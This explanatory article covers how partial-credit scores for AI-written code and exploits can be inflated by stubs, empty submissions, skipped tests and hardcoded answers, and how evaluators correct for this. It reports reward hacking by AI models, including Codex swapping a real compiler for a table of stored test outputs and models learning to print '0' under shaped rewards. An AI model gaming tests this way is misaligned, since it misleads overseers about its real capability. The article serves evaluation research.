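# Superficial near-misses in partial-credit scoring of AI-written code and exploits

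## How code and exploits earn partial credit

In tests of what AI models can do with software, partial credit is any score between zero and full marks for output that does not complete the task. A model writing a program may earn it for the share of automatic checks the program passes, and a model attacking a program may earn it for getting partway to control. Evaluators like such scores because they can rise long before a model fully succeeds. But some output, called a superficial near-miss, earns credit without bringing success any closer. How much it can earn depends on what the grader checks.

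### Tests, flaws and exploits

A unit test runs one small piece of a program on a known input and compares the result with a known answer. Suppose a function should return the number of days in a month of a non-leap year. One unit test calls it with 4, for April, and checks that it returns 30. A test suite is a collection of tests, here perhaps twelve, one per month. Whoever writes the suite usually also has a reference solution, a program they know to be correct. For the calendar function, this could simply look up the answer in a table with twelve entries.

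In a larger benchmark, the reference can be a whole program. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a model gets a finished program, such as the database SQLite, with its documentation but without its source code, and has to rebuild it from scratch. The test suite records how the original behaves on many inputs and checks that the rebuild behaves the same way. Evaluators call these held-out tests because the model never sees them, unlike visible tests, which a model can consult while it works.

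The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as a weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 16-character name but never checks the length of its input. A longer name overwrites memory that holds something else. Often the program then crashes, meaning that it hits an error it cannot recover from and stops. An exploit goes further than a crash by using the flaw for the attacker's own purpose, such as making the program hand over a file that the attacker has no right to read. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker runs code of their choice on the target.

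Much of the difficulty is in turning a crash into an exploit. A proof of concept is an input or program meant to show that someone can trigger a flaw. It does not show that an attacker could use the flaw to cause harm, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. To cause harm, an attacker needs exploit primitives, which are controlled abilities, such as reading a chosen piece of memory, that can be combined into a full exploit. Some flaws may never provide them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that lets a specially made video crash the program. They believe this flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

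### Why evaluators want graded scores

AI developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities so that they can act before models acquire them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes these tests as assessing whether a system is approaching, or has passed, a level of capability that unlocks severe harm. Evaluators can't run the tests continuously, so they need a safety buffer, a margin that triggers the alarm while the model is still short of that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which describes "early warning evaluations" with "alert thresholds". These thresholds should flag a model that may reach the critical level before the next risk assessment.

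A pass/fail score is a poor measure of gradual progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains why. Let Z be a model's underlying score on a task, which may rise smoothly from one model to the next, and let τ be the level the task requires. A pass/fail benchmark reports only A = P(Z > τ), the probability that Z exceeds τ. A stays near zero while Z is far below τ, even if Z is rising, and then increases sharply as Z gets close to τ.

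On longer tasks, a small improvement in per-step accuracy can raise the chance of finishing by more. If an attack has 32 steps, a model gets each one right with the same independent probability p, and the run ends at the first mistake, then the chance of finishing is p³².

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
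| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

With ten runs each, the models in the top two rows would most likely both finish none, although one gets more than twice as far as the other.

The steps of a real attack are not equally hard, but counting them can still show progress before any model finishes the attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had tested models as old as GPT-4o, and until that month all of them would have scored zero if only finished attacks counted. The average number of steps completed gave more information. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished but averaged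 16 steps, against 22 for Mythos Preview. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. AISI says it tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare, and it can't measure that pace with a score that stays at zero.

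The jump can be even larger. Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times when they repeated the experiment.

Coding benchmarks have the same problem. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on 200 programs, and none passed every test for any program. They therefore also report the share of tests passed, but warn that it is useful only for comparing models, because a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. Within a week of the paper, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT 5.5 had solved one of the tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work in unfamiliar code, four of the weaker models earned full credit on between 1.0% and 3.8% of their runs. Their partial-credit scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%,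 with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead.

Developers want graded scores for training too. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem and learns from the differences in their scores. If every attempt fails and every failure scores zero, the model has no differences to learn from. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that this is why some developers have used the share of tests passed as the reward.

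Researchers disagree about how much early warning a graded score can give. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that reported sudden leaps in language models were artefacts of all-or-nothing metrics, and that improvement looks gradual when the metric counts how many small edits separate a model's answer from the right one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, rejects their conclusion that the leaps "evaporate". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes a middle position, which looks right. It argues that the choice of metric explains some leaps, but that changing the metric will not remove the sharp transitions researchers have also found in continuous metrics and in the internal workings of models during training.

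Early warning also depends on precursors, lesser abilities that appear before the dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that this can fail because the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the time between two evaluations, or because the dangerous ability may arrive without the expected precursor. Inflated partial credit adds another way to fail, since the score can rise when there is no precursor.

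### Three families of graded score

Most partial credit for code and exploits comes from one of three calculations. For code the usual one is the pass rate:

pass rate = tests passed / tests in the suite

A full pass is a pass rate of 1. The formula weights all tests equally, so a test of the program's help message counts as much as a test of its central function. It also doesn't reflect why a test passed.

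For attacks, evaluators mostly count stages:

stages reached = flags set / flags available

A flag here is a yes/no mark that the grader sets when the model demonstrates one stage. The stages often form a capability ladder, an ordered list that runs from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, use a ladder of 16 flags, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes each model's average fraction of flags as its ExploitBench score. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) instead turns public solutions to hacking challenges into lists of checkpoints, such as recovering a password or gaining a first foothold on the machine, and counts the ones a model completes. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) surveys several more security benchmarks that score milestones or stages.

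Checklist scoring uses the same arithmetic but counts criteria instead of stages. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) computes the score as the fraction of criteria that the judge marks as met, excluding any that the evidence cannot settle. The criteria need not form a sequence, so a model with a high score may be close to completing the task or may have missed the one essential criterion.

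The remaining family compares the submission with the reference solution:

similarity = how closely the submission matches the reference, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical)

The comparison may look at the text or the structure of the code, using various formulas. Li and colleagues mention work that rewards a model in training for how closely its bug repair resembles the correct one. Because the grader doesn't run the code, this score takes little compute, but it can be low for a correct program written in an unusual way and high for a near-copy with one fatal change. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only what the rebuilt program does, so a model may write it in a different programming language from the original.

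### Superficial and genuine near-misses

Two failed versions of the calendar function show that a higher score can go to the code that is further from working. One is a stub, a function with the right name and interface but no working content, which ignores its input and always returns 31. Seven months have 31 days, so it passes 7 of the 12 tests (58%). The other contains the correct table of month lengths but reads one entry too far, returning February's length for January and running off the end of the table for December. It passes only the test for July (8%), because August also has 31 days. A programmer could fix this version in seconds by subtracting one from the month number, but would still have to write all of the stub's logic.

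The constant 31 is a superficial near-miss because it earns partial credit without reducing the work left before real success. The shifted table also fails, but a small repair would make it succeed, so it is a genuine near-miss. The score can't distinguish the two, so someone has to examine what work remains.

Li and colleagues made much the same distinction when they compared failed programs with a correct one. They call a failed program "helpful" if it stays close to the correct approach and a small patch could plausibly fix it. "Harmful" programs use the wrong core method, are tailored to the tests, or are too slow to finish. A slow program may pass some tests by giving right answers on small inputs, but making it fast enough can require replacing its method, which leaves most of the work still to do.

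Plenty of failed output belongs to neither group. A rebuilt database that stores and retrieves data correctly but lacks half its commands is real progress, though far from finished. Partial credit is meant to measure such progress, and not every low or middling score is noise.

For exploits, whether a near-miss is superficial also depends on the flaw. A crash may be the first step towards an exploit or all the flaw can produce, and the grader records both the same way. If the flaw cannot yield an exploit primitive, more work on the crash will not produce an exploit, and the credit is superficial however skilfully the model found the crash.

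The score is equally misleading whether or not the model intended to fool the grader. A model may return 31 as a placeholder after failing to find a solution, or it may choose 31 because that would pass most of the tests. Either way, the grader awards 7 out of 12 and the same work remains. Intent matters a good deal, though, for how much anyone should trust the model.

### False alarms and hidden changes

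Inflated credit can lead an evaluator to believe a model has a capability it lacks. Suppose a safety team restricts any model that reaches a third of the stages in an attack, and a model gets there by triggering crashes that don't lead to an exploit. The team then delays or locks down a model that cannot carry out the attack, and after a few such false alarms people start ignoring the warnings. Benchmarks that treat a crash as a successful exploit make this error more likely. Lee and Brumley object that these benchmarks do not distinguish finding crashes from building primitives, which is a different skill.

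The opposite error is to miss a real change. If all models pass the easy tests and set the early flags, their scores bunch together, and a breakthrough by one of them adds only a few points. Something similar happened with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI notes that scores were already close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare it with GPT-5.5, so its large lead in developing exploits was hard to see until harder benchmarks appeared. Those high scores may have been legitimate, but unearned credit has the same effect. It raises the floor, which is the score of an empty or do-nothing submission, and leaves less room above it for real differences.

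Changing the threshold does not solve this problem. On the calendar suite, an evaluator could require 8 of 12 tests to exclude the function that always returns 31, but that would also exclude the shifted table, which needs only one subtraction to pass every test.

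## Stubs and empty programs that pass tests

The calendar function that always returns 31 earns credit because 31 is often the right answer. Most real test suites also check error handling and packaging, and a program with no working features can pass both kinds of test.

### How missing code passes a test

Good programs reject bad input, so test suites check that they do. Suppose the calendar function should raise an error, which is Python's way of reporting a problem, when someone asks for month 13. Programmers often write stubs that raise an error on every call, as a reminder to fill them in later. Here is such a stub, followed by a test that it passes:

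```python
def days_in_month(month):
    raise ValueError("not written yet")

def test_rejects_month_13():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        days_in_month(13)
```

The test passes if the call raises a `ValueError`, whatever the reason. If the suite has three tests like this alongside tests for the 12 ordinary months, the stub scores 3 out of 15. A better test would first check that April has 30 days and then try month 13, so that a function must both accept valid input and reject invalid input to pass.

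Whole programs can pass in the same way. A program returns an exit code when it finishes, a number that indicates success or failure. If a test supplies a damaged file and checks only for a failure code, a program that always returns a failure code will pass. When Yang and colleagues built ProgramBench, they ran an automatic check that flagged tests as weak if they checked only the exit code, searched the output for a very short piece of text, or accepted any of several outcomes. The model that wrote the flagged tests then had to revise them.

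Some tests never call the missing code. They may check that a package has a version number, or that a data file is in the right place. Others call a different copy of the code. In *Building to the Test* (2026), coding agents had to deliver a reusable library with features such as sorting and column resizing, and the tests ran on a demo that was supposed to use it. One GPT agent delivered the library but put a second copy of the code inside the demo. Replacing the library with code that does nothing left the score at 29 out of 29. The same replacement broke 12 of the 29 tests for a Claude agent whose demo used its library. Such a replacement is an easy way to find out whether a score depends on the code it is supposed to measure.

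An empty test can pass too, which matters when the model is writing the tests. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) has agents turn requirements into test scenarios in which each step runs a function. A scenario can pass even when all of these functions are empty, because nothing in it can fail. The benchmark therefore adds a stricter score, which a passing test earns only if it also catches faults planted in the program.

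Constant answers do especially well on yes/no tasks, where the better of the two always passes at least half the tests. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) includes an exercise in which a program must print "True" if a number is not prime and "False" if it is. Only 25 of the 99 numbers from 2 to 100 are prime, so a program that always prints "True" would pass about 75% of tests spread evenly over that range.

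Poorly chosen test inputs can let a program that always returns the same value pass every test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero gets full marks. The paper's review of ten benchmarks also found that narrow test inputs led KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, to overstate correctness by about 31 percentage points.

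### Skipped tests and shrinking denominators

A test runner, the program that runs a suite of tests, can skip a test if the machine lacks something the test needs, such as a graphics chip. A skipped test doesn't show whether the code works. If the grader still counts it as a pass, a submission can earn credit for tests that were skipped because the code was too incomplete to test.

Skips are also more common on broken programs, so they don't cancel out as random noise would. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) examined a set of automatic checks on software builds. When the system classified a build as unsafe to run, it skipped the checks that needed a running program. This happened on roughly one in six broken builds and almost no acceptable ones. The system recorded each skip as "nothing found", so even a perfect check that needed a running program could catch at most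 about 84% of broken builds.

Tests can also disappear from the count. A test runner has to load a file before it can count the tests in it, and loading fails if the file imports code that does not exist. Suppose a suite has 100 tests in ten files, and a model leaves out a module that seven of the files import. The other three files load, and 24 of their 30 tests pass. A grader that divides by the number of tests run reports 80%, while the pass rate over the full suite is 24%. If the model then adds a stub for the missing module, all ten files load and the other 70 tests run and fail. The reported score drops from 80% to 24%, even though the same 24 tests pass.

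*FeatureBench* (2026), a benchmark of adding features to existing software, divides by the number of executed tests, so its pass rate depends on which tests count as executed. It also gives a yes/no mark for solving the whole task, which requires the test runner, pytest, to finish without reporting an error. This rules out files that fail to load, but pytest doesn't report an error for a skipped test.

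The obvious remedy is to fix the denominator in advance. Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, did this for a benchmark in which agents install software and get its tests running. For each of 200 projects, a strong coding agent made three attempts to set up an environment in which the whole suite would load. The largest stable count became D, the number of tests there should be, and every later submission receives

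score = min(tests passed, D) / D

An agent that gets only part of the suite to load now loses credit for the tests that don't load. If all three attempts missed some tests, D will be too low, but it will still be the same for every agent.

Scoring needs a separate rule for skipped tests, which should not earn a submission any credit. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) accepts skips when checking that a test environment works, which is sensible because a missing password or graphics chip doesn't mean the installation failed. It also checks that the suite covered its intended scope and didn't stop silently after one error. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted a test file as passing only if at least one of its tests passed and none failed, so a file whose tests were all skipped didn't count.

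*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes such a fault that went unnoticed for about two weeks. An automatic check on a company's software releases reported a pass although one part had run none of its two tests and another had run six of eight. The check looked for failures only among the tests that had produced a result, and found none. Jeon fixed this by comparing the number of tests run with the number expected, and by adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", that blocks the release. Jeon also recommends trying any such check on a case where every test fails to run, which would have exposed the fault immediately.

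### How much an empty submission earns

In *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) measured the floor for each of the 522 tasks in their benchmark, LEGO-REPO, by running the task's test suite on an empty package. In each task, a model must rebuild a real Python package from its public interface after the implementation has been removed, and the package's own test suite grades the result.

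The floor was zero for 435 tasks. On the other 87, the empty package passed at least one test, and they sorted these tasks by cause:

| What the empty package passed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checks of package metadata, version strings or data files | 52 |
| Skipped tests, or tests with no cases to run, that the suite counts as passes | 21 |
| Tests of supporting material supplied with the project | 14 |

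The floor averaged 2.1% of the ceiling across all 522 tasks. Among the 87 tasks with a nonzero floor, it averaged about an eighth, and on nine tasks it was more than half. The extreme case was pandera, a library for checking data, where the empty package passed 1,577 of the 1,807 tests that the original code passes, or 87%. Pandera alone accounts for nearly a third of all the tests that empty packages passed. Measuring the floor is therefore useful even when the average is low, especially for an evaluator who wants to know how a model did on a specific task.

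A stub could score higher than these figures suggest. An empty package has no functions to import, so many test files can't load. A package with the right function names would let those files load, and if its functions always raised errors, it could also pass some of the tests that expect errors.

Doing nothing can also earn a high score outside coding. The benchmark tau-bench tests customer-service agents that look up and change bookings and orders. Some tasks are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the database as it is. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had scored only 35% on the airline tasks. They found a similar problem in WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites. There, a model acting as judge accepted an empty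 reply whenever the right answer was "N/A".

Some benchmarks are designed so that untouched code already earns points. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents working software with planted security flaws to find and repair. It includes a task only if the untouched software scores between 15 and 75 out of 100 on the hidden grader, presumably because much of the software already works. In one experiment, GPT-5.6-Sol made 450 repair attempts at three levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, it averaged 55.8 points but fully repaired the software only 13.3% of the time. Untouched software could score as high as that average, so the average does not show that the model did half the work. Luo and colleagues base their main results on full repairs, which the starting score does not inflate.

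### Subtracting the floor

If an evaluator knows the floor, they can subtract it. Let C be the number of tests the reference solution passes and F the number an empty submission passes, and assume that the reference passes those F tests too. That leaves C − F tests that distinguish the reference from an empty program. A submission that passes all F of the easy tests and k of the others passes F + k in total. Its share of the tests that matter is k / (C − F), and since k is the total passed minus F, this gives

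s = (passed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Jin and colleagues use this formula and clamp the result to between 0 and 1. An empty submission then scores 0 and the reference scores 1.

The formula works equally well with pass rates. Suppose a suite has a floor of 0.30 and a ceiling of 1, and one model scores 0.35 and its successor 0.40. The corrected scores are 0.05 / 0.70 = 0.07 and 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.14. The successor passes twice as many tests beyond what an empty program gets, though its raw score is only 0.05 higher.

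Each task needs its own floor, set at the score the untouched software gets. If SecProbe's 100-point scale is rescaled so that the floor becomes 0 and 100 becomes 1, a score of 80 becomes 0.76 when the untouched software scored 15, but only 0.20 when it scored 75.

The ceiling must also come from the same grading process. A normal install of the Python package markupsafe passes 79 tests, but 41 of them need a compiled component that the rebuilt version in LEGO-REPO lacks. With a ceiling of 79, even a perfect rebuild would score below half. Jin and colleagues avoid this by running the original source code through the same steps as a model's submission.

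Clamping can hide a faulty measurement. In an early round of tests, Jin and colleagues found 22 packages that seemed to pass everything and one that scored 212% of its ceiling, which clamping alone would have turned into a perfect score. The tests could load a copy of the original package already installed on the machine instead of the model's version. The researchers now check which files the tests loaded and give zero if any of the code under test came from outside the submission.

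When the floor is close to the ceiling, each test also has a large effect on the corrected score. Jin and colleagues require a gap of at least five tests, and at that minimum a single test moves the score by 0.2. In 41 of their tasks the gap is under 20 tests. Weighting each task by its gap lowered their system's average score from 0.513 to 0.464. It lowered the average for the same model without their library of reusable components from 0.318 to 0.270. The difference between the two hardly changed, so the comparison is more trustworthy than either average.

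The correction removes only the credit an empty program would get. An empty file passes no tests in the calendar suite, so the floor is zero and the stub that returns 31 still scores 58%. An evaluator could instead set the floor at the best constant answer's score, but that, like a higher threshold, would remove all credit for both the shifted table and the stub.

Subtraction also assumes that a submission passes the same easy tests as the empty one, which may not be true. Subtracting a floor of 38% from the GPT-4o agent's 35% on tau-bench gives a negative score, which is clamped to zero. Yet some of that 35% may have come from real bookings, if the agent changed tickets it should have left alone. An evaluator would have to score the possible and impossible tasks separately to find out.

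Before scoring, Yang and colleagues discard every test that a dummy program passes. FeatureBench bases its pass rate on tests that fail before the feature exists and pass afterwards, so an agent that changes nothing scores zero. But discarding a test can leave a requirement untested. If an evaluator discards the test that checks that month 13 is rejected, a function that accepts any month loses no marks. Adding a valid month to the test keeps the requirement and still makes the stub fail.

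### Rewards for running and printing

Some developers create a floor deliberately when they train models, by rewarding earlier stages such as writing a program that runs. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use this scale:

| What the program does | Functional reward |
|---|---|
| Fails to parse as Python | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

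A one-line program that prints "0" earns a functional reward of 0.6 even if it fails every test. The total reward is 60% functional reward and 40% security score, and a program gets full marks for security if the security scanner finds nothing. Printing "0" therefore earns a total of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76 out of 1.

The scale was meant to help with programs that produce no output, which made up about a quarter of the failures Sijwali and Saha saw in earlier tests. Some of those programs computed a value but never printed it. If the value is right, the program is a genuine near-miss that one more line would fix. But it gets a functional reward of 0.4, less than the program that prints "0" without solving any of the problem.

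Sijwali and Saha have little evidence that the scale helps. They tested four versions of a small model on 20 problems each. The best version wrote valid Python for 60% of them, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, but passed at least one test on only one problem. The other three versions passed no tests. A program that always returns the same answer can sometimes pass one test too. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and say it needs a larger evaluation with a comparison against pass/fail rewards.

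Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did run such a comparison. They trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems in Lua, a language with relatively little training data. Their normal reward was 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise. In two further runs they added a reward of 0.2 for programs that gave a wrong answer but ran without an error. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed every test on two sets of problems kept out of training:

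| Training reward | LiveCodeBench problems | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full passes only | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With the extra 0.2, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With the extra 0.2, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

During training, reward from the extra 0.2 rose faster than reward from full passes. The models often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed a fixed string like "0". The damage is clearest on the Codeforces problems, which resemble the training problems. On LiveCodeBench, the second run's score of 20.16 could be ordinary variation, since two other runs without the extra reward scored 19.87 and 21.58.

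A model can learn to print "0" because doing so sometimes earns more reward than an honest attempt. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability p, crashes with probability c, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong answer. Its expected reward is p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c), while printing "0" reliably earns 0.2. The honest attempt has a higher expected reward only if p is more than a quarter of c. A model that crashes 60% of the time and succeeds 10% of the time averages 0.16 on honest attempts, so it does better by printing "0".

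Making the extra reward smaller may not help much. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same problem, here 32, and adjusts the model according to

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that of 32 attempts at a problem, 8 print "0", 24 crash and none solves it. With a reward of 0.2 for printing, the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so each program that prints "0" gets an advantage of 1.7. With a reward of 0.02, the difference from the average and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, so the advantage is still 1.7. The model therefore learns to print "0" just as strongly with the smaller reward on problems it never solves, which are the ones the extra reward is for. Once all 32 attempts print "0", their rewards are equal and they provide no further training signal.

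Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the visible tests, and the models tended to hardcode the answers. They went back to rewarding full passes only. For OCaml and Fortran, where the model almost never succeeded at first, they added advice to the prompt about common mistakes in the language. A success rate of 0.09%, or about one in 1,100 attempts, was enough for learning to start. Each training step used 128 attempts, so the model could expect its first reward after about nine steps.

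## Hardcoded outputs and code fitted to the visible tests

A program that always prints "0" earns credit only on tests where 0 is the right answer. If a model can read the tests, it can score higher by writing a program that stores the expected answer to each one. Programmers call this hardcoding, and a hardcoded program can get a perfect score without any general method for solving the problem.

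### How stored answers earn credit

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the number of days in February for any year. Every fourth year is a leap year, except that a century year such as 1900 is one only if it divides by 400. The model can see four tests and writes this:

```python
def days_in_february(year):
    answers = {1900: 28, 2000: 29, 2023: 28, 2024: 29}
    return answers.get(year, 28)
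```

The function looks up the four years in the visible tests and returns 28 for every other year. It passes all four tests but gets 2028, a leap year, wrong. It contains none of the leap-year rule, so a programmer would still have to write the entire rule.

The credit depends on how much of the scoring suite the model has seen. Let v be the share of the scoring tests that the model saw, and g the share of the remaining tests that its default answer passes. Then

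pass rate = v + (1 − v) × g

If the suite has ten tests, including the four visible ones, v is 0.4. Out of every 400 years, 303 are not leap years, so if the other six tests use random years, g averages 0.76 and the function scores about 85%. If the whole suite is visible, v is 1 and the function passes every test.

A table of answers can be a correct solution. The earlier calendar function has only twelve valid inputs, so a table with twelve entries handles all of them. Hardcoding is a fault when the program should also handle inputs that the table leaves out.

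Stored answers can also appear in working code. A model may write a general method, find that one test still fails, and add a branch that returns the expected answer for that test's input. This special-casing may hide anything from a trivial slip to a completely wrong method.

Code can fit the visible tests without storing any answers. If each test uses only one feature, a model can write a separate piece of code for each feature and pass every test, although the pieces don't work together. Repeating the tests with new values would expose stored answers but not this fault.

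### Features that work only on their own

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a benchmark that can expose both faults. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The average task has 59 visible tests, each of a single feature, and 93 held-out tests that mostly combine features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can select rows, join two tables and group results. A held-out test may need all three in one query. The reference solution passes both suites, and the measure of interest is

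gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

The researchers ran several coding agents about 2,000 times in all, letting each agent revise its program repeatedly against the visible tests. Final visible scores were close to 100% for nearly every model, so they hardly distinguished good programs from bad ones, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores.

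Three programs from the benchmark show what a visible score can hide:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Compiler" made of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Real compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with isolated features | 100% | 35% | 65 |

A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run. On this task, the agent Codex ran the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" identified each test program by a fingerprint of its text and produced a program that printed the stored output. Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler earlier in the run, but the search procedure around the agent discarded it because the version with the stored outputs scored higher on the visible tests.

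The compiler task has 46 visible tests and 299 held-out ones. The stored answers score higher than the real compiler on the visible tests alone, but on all 345 together they would have scored about 13% and the compiler about 44%.

The database contains no stored answers. Its code for grouping results works on a single table but can't find columns from a joined one, because grouping and joining share no record of which columns exist. Some of this code is useful, since simple queries work, but making the two features work together may mean rewriting most of their code. The 65-point gap is also rough, because the task has only 11 held-out tests and each one changes the pass rate by 9 points.

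Larger programs tend to have larger gaps. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 28 points for each tenfold increase in code size. The body gives 27 points and specifies that this is the increase in the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. But code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap on a new task.

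Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of connections between features, which rises much faster than the number of features. The benchmark's design probably contributes too. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although the larger tasks' reference solutions are about nine times longer. The visible tests therefore check a much smaller part of a large program.

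### How much of the gap is gaming

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", where reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification will pass both suites and any gap reflects gaming. However, a gap doesn't always reflect gaming, because a programmer can build every feature honestly and still make a mistake in connecting them, which widens the gap just as a lookup table does.

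The best evidence against the premise is in the paper's appendix, which reports results for a 186,000-line C compiler that Opus 4.6 wrote in a separate project. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Gaming the visible tests cannot explain this gap, because the compiler's developers never tuned it on SpecBench.

Most of its roughly 50 failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The held-out suite includes 61 tests for such errors, while the visible tests cover ordinary language features. An agent could therefore lose points for a requirement that no visible test checks, even if all its features worked together. The 14.5 points may be too low, because 150 of the held-out tests came from a public collection that the compiler's developers had used while building it.

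An experiment with the visible tests also supports this. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could connect the features once something prompted them to. On the C compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The paper attributes this to some combinations being hard to get right. If so, the gap on those tasks reflects limited ability. Limited ability would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps, doing almost as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones.

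Deliberate exploits such as the stored-answer compiler were rare among the programs the researchers inspected. The most common failure was isolated features, which the researchers accept are not deliberate. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far a visible score overstates a program, but it doesn't reliably indicate gaming or show how much work remains. For example, if a database fails every joined query because one shared function misreads column names, the program is a genuine near-miss, and a one-line repair could remove most of the gap.

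Ordinary errors can also make a program pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, so Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, had another model read the code and look for copied answers. They first trained small models on an arithmetic game in which a model could earn reward by tampering with the checker, then gave them unrelated programming problems with up to three visible tests each. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed the visible tests, the share with hardcoding or similar shortcuts rose from 4% before training to 41% after it. The training had rewarded a different kind of cheating, so the model had learned more than how to tamper with the checker.

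### Held-out cases from the same pool

Held-out tests were much less useful in an earlier benchmark. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each agent could read and edit its solution, the test script and most of the test cases. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's cases, up to ten. They also had a model judge the final code and ran an automatic check for edits to the test files. People then reviewed whatever any of these methods flagged.

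Hardcoding was uncommon on the 145 problems with sound tests. Reviewers found it in 2.1% of programs by Claude Code running Sonnet 4, in 0.7% of those by Codex running GPT-5, and in none by Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other nine problems had faulty tests, most of which accepted only one of several valid answers. On those problems, reviewers found hardcoding in three of the nine programs by Claude Code (33%), four of the nine by Codex (44%), and two of the nine by Gemini CLI (22%).

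Across all three agents, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed a held-out one:

| What reviewers found | Programs |
|---|---|
| Hardcoding or other reward hacking | 7 |
| A rule of thumb that only works on some inputs | 3 |
| A correct but slow method | 3 |
| A missed edge case | 1 |

Four of the 14 were therefore honest mistakes. The held-out cases also missed some bad programs. For the sound problems, Claude Code wrote 30 programs that relied on a rule of thumb, such as solving small inputs by trying every possibility and printing 0 for large ones. Three passed every test, including the held-out ones. Another 24 failed at least one visible test, so an audit of full passes would exclude them, though they could still earn partial credit.

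Every hardcoded solution to a sound problem failed at least one held-out case. The best judge models also caught these solutions, and GPT-5 as a judge raised only one false alarm on the sound problems. The held-out cases therefore added little to what the judge had already found.

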